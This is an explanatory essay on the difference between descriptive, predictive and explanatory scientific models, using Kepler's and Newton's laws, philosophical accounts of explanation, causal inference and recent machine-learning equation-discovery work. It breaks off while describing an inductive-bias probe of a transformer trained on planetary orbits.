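# Descriptive and predictive models in science: what an AI-assisted finding must show before it counts as an explanation

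## What it means to describe, to predict and to explain

A scientific model is a simplified representation of part of the world, usually a set of equations or a computer program, that connects some quantities to others. Scientists use models to describe what they have measured, to predict what they have not yet measured, and to explain why a system behaves as it does. A model can do one of these jobs well and another badly. Machine learning programs, which fit models to data automatically, now find accurate formulas and forecasts in many sciences. This makes the distinction between the three jobs more pressing, because a formula's accuracy does not show that anyone understands why it holds.

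### The planets, before and after Newton

Early in the seventeenth century Johannes Kepler found that the square of a planet's orbital period is proportional to the cube of its mean distance from the Sun, a regularity now called Kepler's third law. If a is the distance in astronomical units (one unit is the Earth's mean distance) and T is the period in years, then a³/T² is the same for every planet, and it equals 1 because the Earth has a = 1 and T = 1. Isaac Newton's *Principia* (third edition, 1726) lists Kepler's distances beside the periods, and the ratio calculated from those figures always differs from 1 by less than one per cent.

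| Planet | a | T | a³/T² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mercury | 0.388 | 0.241 | 1.007 |
| Venus | 0.724 | 0.615 | 1.004 |
| Earth | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Mars | 1.524 | 1.881 | 1.000 |
| Jupiter | 5.197 | 11.862 | 0.997 |
| Saturn | 9.510 | 29.457 | 0.991 |

Newton reported the same proportion, separately, for the four large moons of Jupiter. By the measurements in the *Principia*, the third moon lies 15.141 Jupiter radii from the planet's centre and goes round in 7.155 days, and the fourth lies at 26.63 radii and takes 16.689 days. Both give a ratio of 67.8 in those units. (The two inner moons are no check on the rule, because Newton worked out their distances from their periods.)

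To compare the moons with the planets, we express the periods of both in years and their distances in astronomical units. Io, the innermost of the four moons, has a period of 1 day, 18 hours, 27 minutes and 34 seconds, which is 0.004844 years, and its mean distance from Jupiter is 0.002819 astronomical units. Its a³ is about 2.240 × 10⁻⁸ and its T² is about 2.346 × 10⁻⁵, so a³/T² is about 1/1047.

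There are thus two constants, 1 for bodies that orbit the Sun and 1/1047 for bodies that orbit Jupiter. Kepler's law holds around each centre, but it doesn't explain why the constants differ. An astronomer who wanted the constant for Saturn's moons would have to measure it.

Newton's law of gravitation gives the reason, and the argument is short for a circular orbit. A central body of mass M pulls a body orbiting at radius a towards it with acceleration GM/a², where G is a constant. A body that travels round this circle in time T accelerates towards the centre at 4π²a/T². Setting the two equal gives a³/T² = GM/4π². The ratio therefore depends only on the central mass, provided the orbiting body's mass is small beside M. So 1/1047 is Jupiter's mass as a fraction of the Sun's. Newton made this calculation in Proposition 8, Theorem 8 of the same work, got 1/1067, and noted that this is a way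 to find the quantity of matter in a planet.

Newton's law also gives results for cases that never arose. If the Sun were twice as massive, the constant would be 2, and the Earth at its present distance would complete a year in about 258 days. Kepler's law alone cannot give this result because it does not include the Sun's mass.

### Three kinds of modelling

In *To Explain or to Predict?*, Shmueli (2010) sorted statistical modelling into three kinds by purpose. Descriptive modelling represents the structure of a dataset compactly. Predictive modelling applies a statistical model or an algorithm to data to predict new or future observations. Explanatory modelling tests causal hypotheses by checking whether data support a theory's claim that one thing produces another.

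The same equation can be used to describe, to predict or to explain. Suppose an agronomist fits a regression (an equation that relates an outcome to one or more measured quantities) of crop yield on rainfall across two hundred fields. As a description, the equation shows how much higher the yield was in those fields for each extra centimetre of rain. As a prediction, it estimates the yield of a field outside the two hundred. As an explanation, it implies that rain raises the yield, so irrigation should raise it too. If the wetter fields also have better soil, the description is still correct and the prediction may well be accurate, but the explanation is wrong or at least exaggerates the effect of rain.

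The fitted equation does not show which reading is right. Shmueli conjectures that social scientists almost always test causal theories by fitting regressions of this kind to observational data, and that they rely on the theory for the causal direction.

A good explanation is not necessarily the best predictor. One reason is that theories concern things like poverty or trust, and data contain only imperfect measurements of them. Another is that the expected squared error of a prediction is the sum of the noise in the outcome, the square of the model's bias (the average error caused by its form), and the variance that comes from estimating the model on a limited sample. A researcher who wants the true relation tries to remove the bias, but one who wants accurate predictions minimises the sum and may accept some bias to reduce the variance.

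A false model can predict better than a correct one when data are limited. In a made-up example, a drug raises a blood measurement by 0.1 units on average, individual patients vary with a variance of 1, and a trial has 25 patients. The correct model includes the drug's effect and has to estimate it, which adds a variance of 1/25, or 0.04, so its expected squared error for the next patient is 1.04. A model with no drug effect has nothing to estimate, but its bias of 0.1 adds 0.01, so its expected squared error is 1.01. With 2,500 patients, the variance from estimation falls to 0.0004, and the correct model predicts better.

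Researchers often treat explanation and prediction as the same goal. Shmueli cites a search with Otto Koppius of 1,072 papers from two leading information systems journals. Only 52 were empirical papers that made predictive claims, and only seven of those built or tested a predictive model properly. Prediction is no less worthwhile than explanation. A strong predictive model shows how predictable a phenomenon is, and if the best available theory predicts it far less well, theorists still have something to find.

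A descriptive model is a compact summary of how measured quantities are related in the available data. A predictive model is designed to predict outcomes in new cases and is judged by how accurately it does so. An explanatory model specifies what the outcome depends on, and therefore what would happen if someone changed one of those factors. This definition of an explanatory model is broader than Shmueli's, which assumes that a theory already exists, because an automated search may find a candidate model before anyone has a theory to support it.

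### How a model can be predictive and still descriptive

Many writers call an accurate machine-learning model predictive but also say that it only describes. In *From Observation to Insight*, Posner, Lei and Schölkopf (2026) judge that the models that predict protein structures "remain fundamentally descriptive". This seems to contradict Shmueli's definitions, in which descriptive modelling does not aim at prediction.

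"Descriptive" has two opposites. Shmueli contrasts it with "predictive" to separate models by their purpose, while philosophers contrast it with "explanatory" to separate them by their content. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation* illustrates the philosophers' use with a field guide to birds, which may describe a species' appearance accurately in every detail without explaining anything a biologist wants explained, such as how the species came to look that way.

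Kepler's law predicts cases outside its original data, but it is still descriptive because it doesn't explain why periods and distances go together. Astronomers discovered the asteroid Ceres in 1801, long after Kepler's death. The law gives a period of 4.6 years for its mean distance from the Sun of 2.77 astronomical units, and Ceres does take about 4.6 years to complete an orbit. Posner and colleagues make a similar point about neural networks. They cite networks trained on planetary orbits that forecast the paths accurately without having learned Newton's mechanics. Their claim is general, though, and it supports their case for a different design of model, so whether a particular network holds more than a summary of its data still has to be tested.

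In machine learning, "prediction" means whatever a model returns for an input, even when the input closely resembles the training data. "Output" is a safer word for this, because a program can produce many outputs without making any novel predictions. Philosophers of science often reserve "novel prediction" for a correct result that the theory was not built or selected to fit, although they dispute what exactly makes a result novel.

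### Accounts of explanation

Philosophers have spent nearly eighty years trying to identify what Newton's law has that Kepler's lacks. The modern discussion starts with *Studies in the Logic of Explanation* (Hempel and Oppenheim, 1948), which proposed that to explain something is to deduce it from laws. On this account, an explanation is an argument whose conclusion describes the thing to be explained. The premises must be testable and true, and they must include at least one general law without which the conclusion would not follow.

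One of Hempel and Oppenheim's examples is a mercury thermometer plunged into hot water. The column drops briefly and then climbs. The glass warms and expands first, so the mercury sinks; then the heat reaches the mercury, which expands much more than glass does. The drop and the rise follow logically from the laws of expansion and the facts about the thermometer. Laws can have explanations too. Galileo's law of falling bodies, for example, follows from Newton's laws together with the mass and radius of the Earth. Hempel and Oppenheim concluded that explanation and prediction share one logical form and differ only in timing. The same deduction explains an event if the scientist already knows it happened, and predicts it if the scientist makes the deduction beforehand.

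The standard objection is that a deduction can meet these conditions without explaining its conclusion. When the Sun is 30 degrees above the horizon, a 10-metre flagpole casts a shadow 17.3 metres long. One can deduce the length of the shadow from the height of the pole, the angle of the Sun and the fact that light travels in straight lines. One can also deduce the height of the pole from the length of the shadow. Both deductions meet the conditions, but only the first is an explanation, because the pole's height does not depend on its shadow. Similarly, one can calculate Jupiter's mass from Io's orbit, but the orbit does not explain the mass. This matters for any formula that a search program finds, because one can solve an equation for any of its variables, and the algebra does not show which quantities depend on which.

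A valid deduction can also rely on irrelevant facts. The philosopher Wesley Salmon gave the example of a man who regularly takes birth control pills and does not become pregnant. It is true, and perhaps even a law, that no man who regularly takes the pills becomes pregnant, and it follows that this man will not. But the pills don't explain why, because he would not have become pregnant without them.

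An obvious fix is to require that an explanation cite causes, but causes must then be separated from mere correlates. The usual test case is a barometer. A storm is more likely after the barometer's reading falls, but the falling reading doesn't cause the storm; a drop in air pressure causes both. Salmon's early account counted a factor as relevant if the outcome has a different probability with the factor than without it. The barometer reading is relevant by that measure, at least until someone also records the air pressure, after which the reading no longer changes the probability of a storm.

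The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that quite different causal structures can share all their statistical relations, so even unlimited data on those relations may not show which structure is correct. For example, if B causes both A and C, then A and C are correlated, but the correlation vanishes among cases with the same value of B. The same pattern appears if A causes B and B causes C.

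Salmon later based explanation on physical processes, such as a moving billiard ball, that carry influence continuously from one place to another. Christopher Hitchcock replied that a struck ball carries both chalk from the cue and momentum, but only the momentum affects where the next ball goes. Newton's gravity is also a problem for Salmon's account, because it acts across empty space with no connecting process. Read literally, the account would imply that Newton's theory explains nothing, which few philosophers will accept.

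James Woodward's account starts from experiments instead. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* (2023) describes it, C causes E if some possible intervention on C would change E or its probability. An intervention is a change that someone makes to C from outside and that can affect E only through C. This definition resolves the earlier puzzles. Pushing the barometer's needle down by hand does not cause a storm. Sawing two metres off the flagpole shortens its shadow, but shortening the shadow with a screen does not change the pole's height. Stopping the pills does not make a man more likely to become pregnant.

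On this view, an explanation has to answer what Woodward calls "what-if-things-had-been-different questions". For example, the electric field around a long straight wire with charge spread evenly along it has strength λ/2πε₀r, where λ is the charge per unit length, r is the distance from the wire and ε₀ is a constant. This formula follows from Coulomb's law, which gives the force between charges. The same method shows how the field would differ if the wire were bent into a loop or flattened into a sheet. The wire's colour is not part of the explanation, because repainting the wire would not change the field.

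Woodward also considers a relation's invariance, meaning the range of such changes under which it continues to hold. Hooke's law, by which the force of a spring grows in proportion to its extension, holds only until the spring stretches too far. Newton's law of gravitation holds over a much wider range of changes in mass and distance, but fails where the effects of general relativity become large.

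Invariance comes in degrees, so the contrast between Kepler and Newton is not sharp. If Mars were moved to twice its distance from the Sun, its period would lengthen as Kepler's law requires, so the law correctly predicts the result of one intervention. But Kepler had no data on a planet that had been moved. We know from Newton's law that the relation would still hold after the move, and that a heavier Sun would change it.

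In biology, an explanation often seems incomplete if it states only that changing one thing will change another. A randomised trial can establish that a drug causes recovery even when nobody knows how the drug works. In *Thinking About Mechanisms*, Machamer, Darden and Craver (2000) argued that explaining a phenomenon in molecular biology and neuroscience means describing its mechanism, which they defined as "entities and activities organized such that they are productive of regular changes". One of their examples is how a signal passes between nerve cells. The first cell releases transmitter molecules, which diffuse across the gap between the cells and bind to receptors on the second cell, changing its voltage. Each step leads to the next, so the explanation is incomplete if any step is unknown. On this account, a model that fits the data well explains the phenomenon only if its parts also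 correspond to parts of the system.

Philosophers disagree about how much detail a mechanism needs. The Hodgkin–Huxley model of the nerve impulse gave a role to channels in the cell membrane without specifying the molecules that open and close them. Carl Craver regards it as a sketch of a mechanism for that reason, but other philosophers answer that leaving out detail can improve an explanation. Machamer and colleagues did not claim that every scientific explanation describes a mechanism.

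Philip Kitcher held that a science explains by deriving many different facts from a few patterns of argument that it reuses. Newton's treatment of the Moon in the *Principia* is an example. The Moon is about 60 Earth radii away, and if it stopped moving sideways it would fall about 15 Paris feet (an old French unit) in its first minute. If gravity weakens with the square of the distance, it is 60 × 60 times stronger at the Earth's surface, so a stone there should fall about 15 feet in its first second. Christiaan Huygens had measured that fall with pendulums and found the same distance. One law therefore covers both the stone and the Moon, which had previously needed separate accounts.

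Kitcher answered the flagpole problem by arguing that scientists already explain an object's size by how it came into being. Deriving sizes from shadows would add another pattern without yielding any new conclusions. Eric Barnes objected that Newton's equations work backwards in time as well as forwards. An astronomer can use the same laws, just as economically, to derive the planets' current positions from next year's, but people do not usually think that next year's positions explain today's.

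### What an explanation adds to a summary

Posner and colleagues state that there is no consensus on any one of these accounts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises the possibility that no single account could fit every science, since biologists who look for mechanisms and physicists who look for laws may want different things from an explanation. Bas van Fraassen went further and argued that what counts as an explanation depends on the question. Someone who asks why a conductor is warped may want to know why this one is warped and not its neighbour, or why it is warped now when it was straight before, and these questions need different answers.

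Despite their disagreements, these philosophers all accept that a set of statements can be true, precise and well supported and still explain nothing. Almost no one defends the test cases of the shadow, the barometer or the pills as explanations, and an account that admits them is considered defective for that reason. Van Fraassen did tell a story in which a tower owes its height to the shadow its builder wanted, but critics replied that the builder's wish explains the height, not the shadow. The bad examples don't show which factors make a difference to the outcome or in which direction the dependence runs, and a summary can be accurate without showing this.

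Woodward's account turns this shared demand into a laboratory test more directly than the others do. It requires neither a universal law, which biology seldom has, nor a complete mechanism, which may take decades to find. Researchers can judge a fitted formula clearly by changing the supposed cause and seeing whether the outcome follows. The account's weakness is its limited coverage. Some philosophers hold that science also contains explanations that cite no causes. One candidate is physicists' argument for why magnets and fluids behave alike near their critical points, which shows that most of the physical differences between them do not matter. Woodward allows for such explanations but does not try to say what makes them good.

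## Why automated search tends to find descriptions

An automated search for a scientific model starts with candidate models, data, and a score for how well each candidate fits the data. The program tries candidates, keeps those that score well, and returns the best one it has found. Training a neural network is similar, except that the candidates are all the possible settings of the network's adjustable numbers, and the program moves between them in small steps.

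BACON was one of the earliest such programs. Patrick Langley, Herbert Simon and their colleagues built it to look for ratios, products and differences that stay constant across measurements, and it could rediscover the forms of well-known laws, as King recounts in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026). Newton's table of the planets illustrates this kind of search. From Mercury to Saturn, a/T falls from 1.61 to 0.32, while a²/T rises from 0.62 to 3.07. Because one falls as the other rises, the next step is to try their product, a³/T², which is the constant ratio of Kepler's third law. The search ends with this description because the program looks only for constants.

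### Many models fit equally well

A score can identify the right model only if the wrong ones score worse. Breiman (2001) argued in *Statistical Modeling* that they often don't, and called this the Rashomon effect, after the film in which witnesses to a crime report the same facts but tell different stories. Suppose a researcher has measured 30 variables and wants the best linear equation that uses five of them. There are about 140,000 ways to choose the five, and usually many of the resulting equations have errors within 1% of the lowest, even on test data not used for fitting. Breiman gives three such equations as an example. Only one variable appears in more than one of them, with a coefficient of −0.6 in one equation and −13.2 in another. A scientist who wanted to know which variables matter would get a different answer from each equation.

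More flexible models behave the same way. Breiman trained a small neural network 100 times on simple data, changing only the random starting values, and found 32 distinct solutions with about the same test error. *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (Rudin, 2025) points out that a modeller in this position cannot tell which model generated the data.

In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) studied what happens when someone uses a model produced by an underspecified training procedure. They call a procedure underspecified if it could return many different models that score about equally well on held-out data of the same kind as the training data. One of their examples is a standard epidemic model, in which infected people pass on the disease at a rate β and stay infectious for D days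 on average. While almost everyone is still susceptible, the number of infected people grows at a rate of β − 1/D per day. Early case counts therefore determine β − 1/D but not β or D separately.

Suppose the early growth rate is 0.1 per day. An illness that lasts 20 days and spreads slowly fits the early case counts as well as one that lasts two days and spreads fast.

| | D = 20, β = 0.15 | D = 2, β = 0.6 |
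|---|---|---|
| Early growth rate per day | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Share of the population infected at the peak | 30% | 1.5% |
| Early growth rate if people halve their contacts | 0.025 | −0.2 |

The last row matters most for explanation. Halving contacts halves β, which only slows the first epidemic but ends the second. In the simulations by D'Amour and colleagues, the outcome depended on an arbitrary starting guess for D, and models with identical fits forecast peaks that differed by orders of magnitude. Epidemiologists avoid this problem by using information from outside the case counts, such as how long patients carry the virus and how often people meet.

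The same thing happens with real data. A genetic risk score adds up the effects of many DNA variants to predict a trait. People tend to inherit neighbouring variants together, so researchers group these variants and use one to represent each group, although any variant in the group might be the one that affects the trait. D'Amour and colleagues built 1,000 scores for eye pressure that used different representative variants. The scores were about equally accurate for British participants in UK Biobank, a large medical database. Their accuracy varied far more for "non-British" participants, and a score's accuracy in the first group was a poor guide to its accuracy in the second (the rank correlation was 0.135, where 1 would mean the same order in both). The researchers found similar instability in image recognition, language processing and health records.

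None of this means that the right model is absent. It may well be among the equally good ones, but the score gives the program no reason to return it. More varied data can break some of these ties: once the epidemic nears its peak, for example, the two curves separate. (A search over so many candidates also finds patterns that hold only by chance, which is a different problem.)

Sometimes one model does score higher, but it is the wrong one. D'Amour and colleagues cite a skin-cancer classifier that relied heavily on the surgical ink doctors drew around suspicious lesions. The ink reflects a doctor's judgement, which may draw on information missing from the photograph, so a model that uses the ink can score higher than one that uses only the skin's appearance.

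### The truer model can predict worse

A false model can also outscore a correct one with no such clue in the data, as in the example of the drug trial with 25 patients. The reason lies in how noise, bias and variance add up to a prediction's expected error, a sum that Colbaugh, Glass and Johnson (2013) derive step by step in *Predictive Non-Equilibrium Social Science*. Let the outcome be y = f(x) + ε, where f is the true relation and ε is noise with mean zero and variance σ². Let f̂ be the model fitted to one sample, and let E f̂ be the average of such models over all the samples the researcher might have drawn. The error on a new case is then

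y − f̂(x) = ε + [f(x) − E f̂(x)] + [E f̂(x) − f̂(x)].

Now square this and take the average. The products of different terms vanish, because the first and last terms both average zero and the noise in a new case is independent of the old sample. What remains is

expected squared error = σ² + [f(x) − E f̂(x)]² + Var f̂(x),

the sum of noise, squared bias and variance. The appendix to Shmueli's paper gives the condition under which leaving a variable out of a correct equation lowers this sum. For a linear equation and one omitted variable, with both variables standardised (rescaled to have mean 0 and variance 1), the shorter equation predicts better when

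σ² > β₂² · n · (1 − r²),

where β₂ is the omitted variable's true coefficient, n is the number of cases and r is the correlation between the omitted variable and the one that stays.

Suppose y = x₁ + 0.3x₂ + noise, where the noise has variance 1 and x₁ and x₂ are correlated at 0.9. Then 1 − r² is 0.19, and the shorter equation, which omits x₂, predicts better when 0.09 × n × 0.19 is less than 1. With 50 cases this product is 0.86, so leaving out x₂ improves the predictions. With 200 cases it is 3.4, and the full equation predicts better. The differences are small. For new outcomes at the same values of x₁ and x₂, the expected squared error with 50 cases is 1.037 for the shorter equation and 1.040 for the full one. With 200 cases, the errors are 1.022 and 1.010.

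The shorter equation makes a much larger error about what y depends on. It omits x₂, which usually rises with x₁, so its coefficient for x₁ includes part of the effect of x₂ and is about 1 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 1.27 instead of 1. If the full equation is the causal one, raising x₁ by one unit while holding x₂ fixed will raise y by 1, not 1.27. Raising x₂ alone by one unit will raise y by 0.3, whereas the shorter equation implies no change.

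The shorter equation's predictions are almost as accurate, because they are wrong mainly in cases that very rarely occur. For example, when x₁ = 1 and x₂ = −1, the true mean of y is 0.7 and the shorter equation gives 1.27. But among cases with x₁ = 1, x₂ averages 0.9 with a standard deviation of 0.44, so a value of −1 is more than four standard deviations away. Observational data will almost never include such a case, though an experimenter could create one.

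The full equation eventually predicts better as the data grow, but in this example the shorter one predicts better up to 58 cases. If the correlation were 0.99, it would do so up to 558. Under Shmueli's condition, noisy data, a small omitted effect, and an omitted variable that barely varies in the sample also favour the shorter equation. Hagerty and Srinivasan, whom Shmueli quotes, concluded from the same mathematics in 1991 that a researcher cannot validly infer that the model with the higher predictive accuracy is the truer one.

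Colbaugh and colleagues found a similar trade-off in 6,000 emails, half of them spam. They summarised each email's word counts with a varying number of terms and trained a classifier on the summaries. Adding terms always reproduced the word counts more faithfully, but the classifier was most accurate with about 25 terms and steadily less accurate beyond that. This confirms that, in real data, a more faithful summary can give less accurate predictions. It is weaker evidence about explanation, because even a faithful record of an email's words only describes the email.

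### Observation does not settle what an intervention would do

Some questions stay open however much data the search has. Suppose X and Y are standardised and jointly normal, with a correlation of 0.6. At least three causal models produce exactly this distribution. In the table, U, V and Z are unobserved, independent standard normal variables.

| Model | How the values arise | Mean Y where X happens to be 2 | Mean Y if someone sets X to 2 |
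|---|---|---|---|
| X causes Y | X = U; Y = 0.6X + 0.8V | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Y causes X | Y = V; X = 0.6Y + 0.8U | 1.2 | 0 |
| Z causes both | X = 0.775Z + 0.632U; Y = 0.775Z + 0.632V | 1.2 | 0 |

An experimenter who sets X to 2 overrides the rule that normally gives X its value and leaves the other rule alone. If X causes Y, the mean of Y moves to 1.2. If Y causes X, the mean of Y stays at 0, because Y doesn't depend on X. Any set of observations is equally probable under all three models, so a score based on fit cannot distinguish them, however many cases there are. All three models will also forecast Y from X equally well, as long as nobody interferes with X.

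Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020) proved the causal hierarchy theorem in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*. They sort questions about a system into three levels, following Judea Pearl: what an observer would see, what would happen if someone intervened, and what would have happened in a particular case if things had gone differently. The theorem states that for almost every system, complete knowledge at one level leaves some questions at the next level unanswered. (A system drawn at random from any smooth distribution has zero probability of being an exception.) There are no exceptions between the first two levels, so for any system there is another that produces the same observations but responds differently to some intervention.

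A correlation can even have the opposite sign from the causal effect. In one of Bareinboim and colleagues' examples, the survival rate is 43 percentage points higher among patients who take a drug than among those who don't. But 25% of patients would survive if everyone took it, compared with 40% if nobody did. The drug helps a minority of patients, and most of those who take it belong to that minority. An accurate forecasting model would correctly predict higher survival for patients who take the drug, but a health official who read the model as an explanation and gave the drug to everyone would cause more deaths.

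The absence of a correlation does not rule out a causal effect, either. In another of their examples, half the patients recover whether or not they take a treatment. In one model that fits these data, the treatment has no effect. In a second model that fits equally well, a quarter of all patients would recover only with the treatment, but none of them happen to receive it, so treating everyone would raise the recovery rate from 50% to 75%.

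Experiments have the same kind of limit. If a randomised trial finds that half the patients survive with a treatment and half without it, the treatment may do nothing, or it may save half of the patients and kill the other half. The totals are the same either way, so they don't show whether a particular patient who died after treatment would have lived without it.

Observational research can find causes, but the theorem shows that it needs assumptions from somewhere other than the data. Bareinboim and colleagues deny that the theorem makes such research impossible, and much of their field is about inferring causes from observations together with assumptions. Wang, Richardson and Robins (2025), in *Causal Inference*, likewise write that causal inference requires assumptions beyond those of an analysis of associations. Some of these assumptions are easy to defend. If X happened before Y, for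 instance, then Y did not cause X, which rules out one of the three models in the table but leaves a common cause possible.

### A search can use only the variables its builders supply

Air pressure explains both the storm and the falling barometer, but a search limited to records of storms and barometer readings cannot return a formula that contains air pressure. King describes this as the usual situation for a predictive model, in which people choose the problem, the training data, the form of the inputs and outputs, and the measure of success.

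A search can find how a variable matters only if that variable varies in the data. Suppose the data include each planet's distance a, its period T, and the mass M of the body it orbits, in units of the Sun's mass. All the planets orbit the Sun, so M is 1 in every row. The formulas a³/T² = 1, a³/T² = M, a³/T² = M² and a³/T² = 1/M then fit equally well, and a search that selects the shortest formula that fits will drop M. Adding Jupiter's moon Io to the data singles out a³/T² = M, because Io's ratio and Jupiter's mass are both 1/1047, whereas M² is about 1/1,096,000. This tests the formula only if astronomers measured Jupiter's mass in some other way, such as by its pull on other planets. If they calculated the mass from Io's orbit using Newton's method, the formula would be bound to fit.

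Choosing the variables is often the hardest part of the science. Mass, charge and temperature seem obvious things to measure only because earlier scientists invented the concepts. A camera records pixels and a gene sequencer records letters. Posner and colleagues regard getting from such raw measurements to the right variables as an open problem for both causal methods and equation discovery. They cite a proof that the separate factors behind such data cannot be identified from observation alone, because infinitely many sets of variables fit the data equally well.

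### What built-in assumptions can do

All of these difficulties arise for a search that relies on its score alone. No actual search does, because every learning method also has an inductive bias, a tendency to select certain kinds of function when many fit the data. Builders can choose this bias so that the search favours candidates that resemble laws.

One common choice is sparsity, a preference for formulas with few terms. SINDy, a widely used method, starts with a list of possible terms and looks for a few that fit the data. A list of 20 terms allows about a million selections, but only 1,350 use three terms or fewer. Sparsity can also favor a wrong equation, since the one that wrongly omitted x₂ was the sparser one.

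Symmetry removes candidates by reducing the number of variables a law can depend on. The positions of two bodies in space take six numbers to describe. If the strength of the force between them doesn't depend on where the pair is or which way it is turned, it can depend on only one number, the distance between them. Locality, the assumption that things act only on their neighbours, can remove even more candidates. Suppose a program has to learn how the temperatures at 100 points along a metal rod determine the temperatures a second later. A linear rule that lets every point affect every other has 10,000 coefficients. If each point responds only to itself and its two neighbours, and the same rule holds all along the rod, the rule has only three.

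Connecting observations to interventions requires assumptions about causes. Suppose a researcher knows that x₂ affects both x₁ and y, and that nothing else affects both. Then the coefficient of x₁ in the full equation, which is 1, is the effect on y of raising x₁ by one unit. Without that knowledge, the regression would give the same coefficient, but the researcher would not be justified in interpreting it as a causal effect.

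With suitable assumptions, programs have recovered real laws. In *Rediscovering orbital mechanics with machine learning*, Lemos, Jeffrey and colleagues (2022) used 30 years of positions and velocities for 31 bodies, comprising the Sun, the planets and the larger moons. They trained a neural network to calculate an interaction for each pair of bodies. The program added up the interactions on each body and divided the total by an adjustable number for that body to get its acceleration. They then ran symbolic regression, an automated search for a short formula that fits, on the interactions the network had learned. Of more than a hundred million candidates, Newton's law of gravitation had the best balance of accuracy and simplicity.

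The program also estimated the masses, which nobody had supplied. Its estimates were off by 9.1% on average at first, and by 1.6% after Lemos and colleagues replaced the network with the formula and refitted the masses. As expected, the errors were largest for bodies that barely affect others, such as small moons, because the orbit of such a body hardly depends on its own mass.

The formula predicted three further years of orbits more accurately than the network it came from. Breiman had argued that accuracy generally requires complex models. In his comparisons, combining many decision trees cut the error in recognising letters from 12.4% to 3.4%. Rudin replies that researchers can have causality, simplicity and accuracy without the limitations that worried Breiman. The orbit result supports Rudin's view for at least one system, though gravity is an unusually favourable case because it has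 a short, almost exact law.

Lemos and colleagues acknowledge that they supplied much of the physics. Their model divides the total interaction by an adjustable number. This is Newton's second law, and it is why the interaction counts as a force and the number as a mass. They also built in his third law by making the two interactions in each pair equal and opposite. They gave the network only relative positions and used random rotations during training to make it disregard direction. They gave the formula search the distance between the bodies as an input. The program still had to find how the force depends on mass and distance, which is a substantial part of Newton's achievement, but most of what makes the formula explanatory was there before the search began. Scientists can use the formula to work out what would happen if the Sun were heavier because the second law already states how bodies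 respond to forces.

A more recent system, *AI-Newton* (Fang, Jian and colleagues, 2025), starts with less. It works from 46 simulated experiments with balls, springs, slopes and orbiting bodies. It searches for relations that hold in one experiment, tests them in others, and turns useful quantities into new concepts. For example, it can define a ball's mass by how far the ball stretches a particular spring. When a law fails in a new setting, the program tries to repair it by adding a simple term. Kinetic energy stays constant when balls collide elastically but not when springs are involved, so the program adds a term for the energy in the spring. On average, it arrived at about 90 concepts and 50 general laws, including the conservation of energy and Newton's second law.

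Fang and colleagues describe this as discovery "without supervision or prior physical knowledge". The program defined mass and energy for itself, which goes well beyond fitting a formula to variables that people have chosen. But its builders supplied the division of the world into balls, springs and slopes, the coordinates of space and time, and the operations of algebra and calculus. Their formal language also has a category for properties that belong to an object alone, such as mass. They generated the data by solving Newtonian equations of motion and adding random errors, so a compact set of laws was certain to exist. The program had an advantage over Lemos and colleagues' search because it could compare experiments that varied one parameter at a time, and to that extent it learned from interventions, although only simulated ones.

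Xia and Zhang (2026), in *Data-driven Progressive Discovery of Physical Laws*, went from Kepler's third law to Newton's law of gravitation in steps. Their program received the two masses M and m, the distance R, the period T, and the force F, which they had calculated from the motion using Newton's second law. For a circular orbit, this makes F equal to m × 4π²R/T², so the program largely recovered the rule used to calculate F when it produced that relation. The real finding was Kepler's law, T² = 4π²R³/GM. Substituting this for T² in the equation for F gives F = GMm/R².

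The program could not find how the orbital period depends on mass from solar system data alone, because the Sun's mass is the same for every planet. Xia and Zhang therefore added data on planets of other stars and on pairs of stars that orbit each other, and the program then found that the period depends on the sum of the two masses. This result, too, may be circular. Astronomers usually calculate the masses of paired stars by applying this same law to their orbits, so the catalogue values may already contain the relation that the program found.

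An exact match with a known law can be close to guaranteed. *Prediction Is Not Physics* (2026) reports a sparse regression that recovered the exact energy formulas for a projectile, a pendulum and a mass on a spring. Because the regression had the true energy as its target and the correct terms in its list, the paper warns that the result shows only that the procedure works, not that it discovered anything. Systems built on language models raise a related doubt, because their training text includes the laws they are supposed to rediscover. *Pixel2Phys* (2026), a paper on finding equations in videos, argues that simply prompting a model that handles images and text mainly leads it to retrieve and recombine what it has already learned.

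Posner and colleagues observe that equation discovery has succeeded mostly on isolated systems whose equations were already known. Xia and Zhang also looked for something new, in experiments on fluid heated from below. The classical law for such a fluid relates the Nusselt number Nu, which measures how much heat crosses the fluid, to the cube root of the Rayleigh number Ra, which measures how strongly the heating drives the flow. Measurements depart somewhat from this law. The program found a straight line after bringing in a further quantity, the thermal expansion αΔT:

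log(Nu · αΔT) = ⅓ log(Ra · (αΔT)³) − 1.2.

Xia and Zhang take this as a sign that earlier work overlooked a role for thermal expansion. But a third of the logarithm of (αΔT)³ is just the logarithm of αΔT, so the new quantity cancels from both sides and leaves the classical law, log Nu = ⅓ log Ra − 1.2. A measurement 10% above the old line is still 10% above the new one. The graph looks straighter because αΔT, which differs between experiments, now spreads the points out along the line.

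## What neural networks trained on planetary orbits learned

Planetary motion is a useful test of whether an accurate neural network has learned more than a description, because the explanation is already known. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer, the type of network behind language models, on 10 million simulated solar systems. Each had one star and up to ten planets. The researchers left out the planets' pull on one another, so every planet followed a fixed ellipse. They recorded every body's position at regular intervals and wrote the positions out as one long sequence. The network had 109 million adjustable numbers and learned to predict the next position from the earlier ones. It never received masses, velocities or forces.

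The network's forecasts had an R² above 0.9999 on solar systems it had not seen. R² is the share of variation that a model accounts for, so 1 is perfect. A rule that repeats the last position also does well, because planets move little between observations. But the network's mean squared error was about 6,000 times smaller than that rule's for forecasts one step ahead, and about 1,000 times smaller for forecasts 100 steps ahead.

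A program that fitted an ellipse to the past positions could do this too, without representing force. Vafa and colleagues therefore needed a test other than accuracy.

### The inductive bias probe

Infinitely many functions can fit the same hundred data points, so the function a network learns shows its inductive bias. If a network has learned Newtonian mechanics, it should favour functions of the planet's position and velocity relative to the star and the masses of both bodies. These quantities make up the state, which determines the planet's future motion under Newton's laws.

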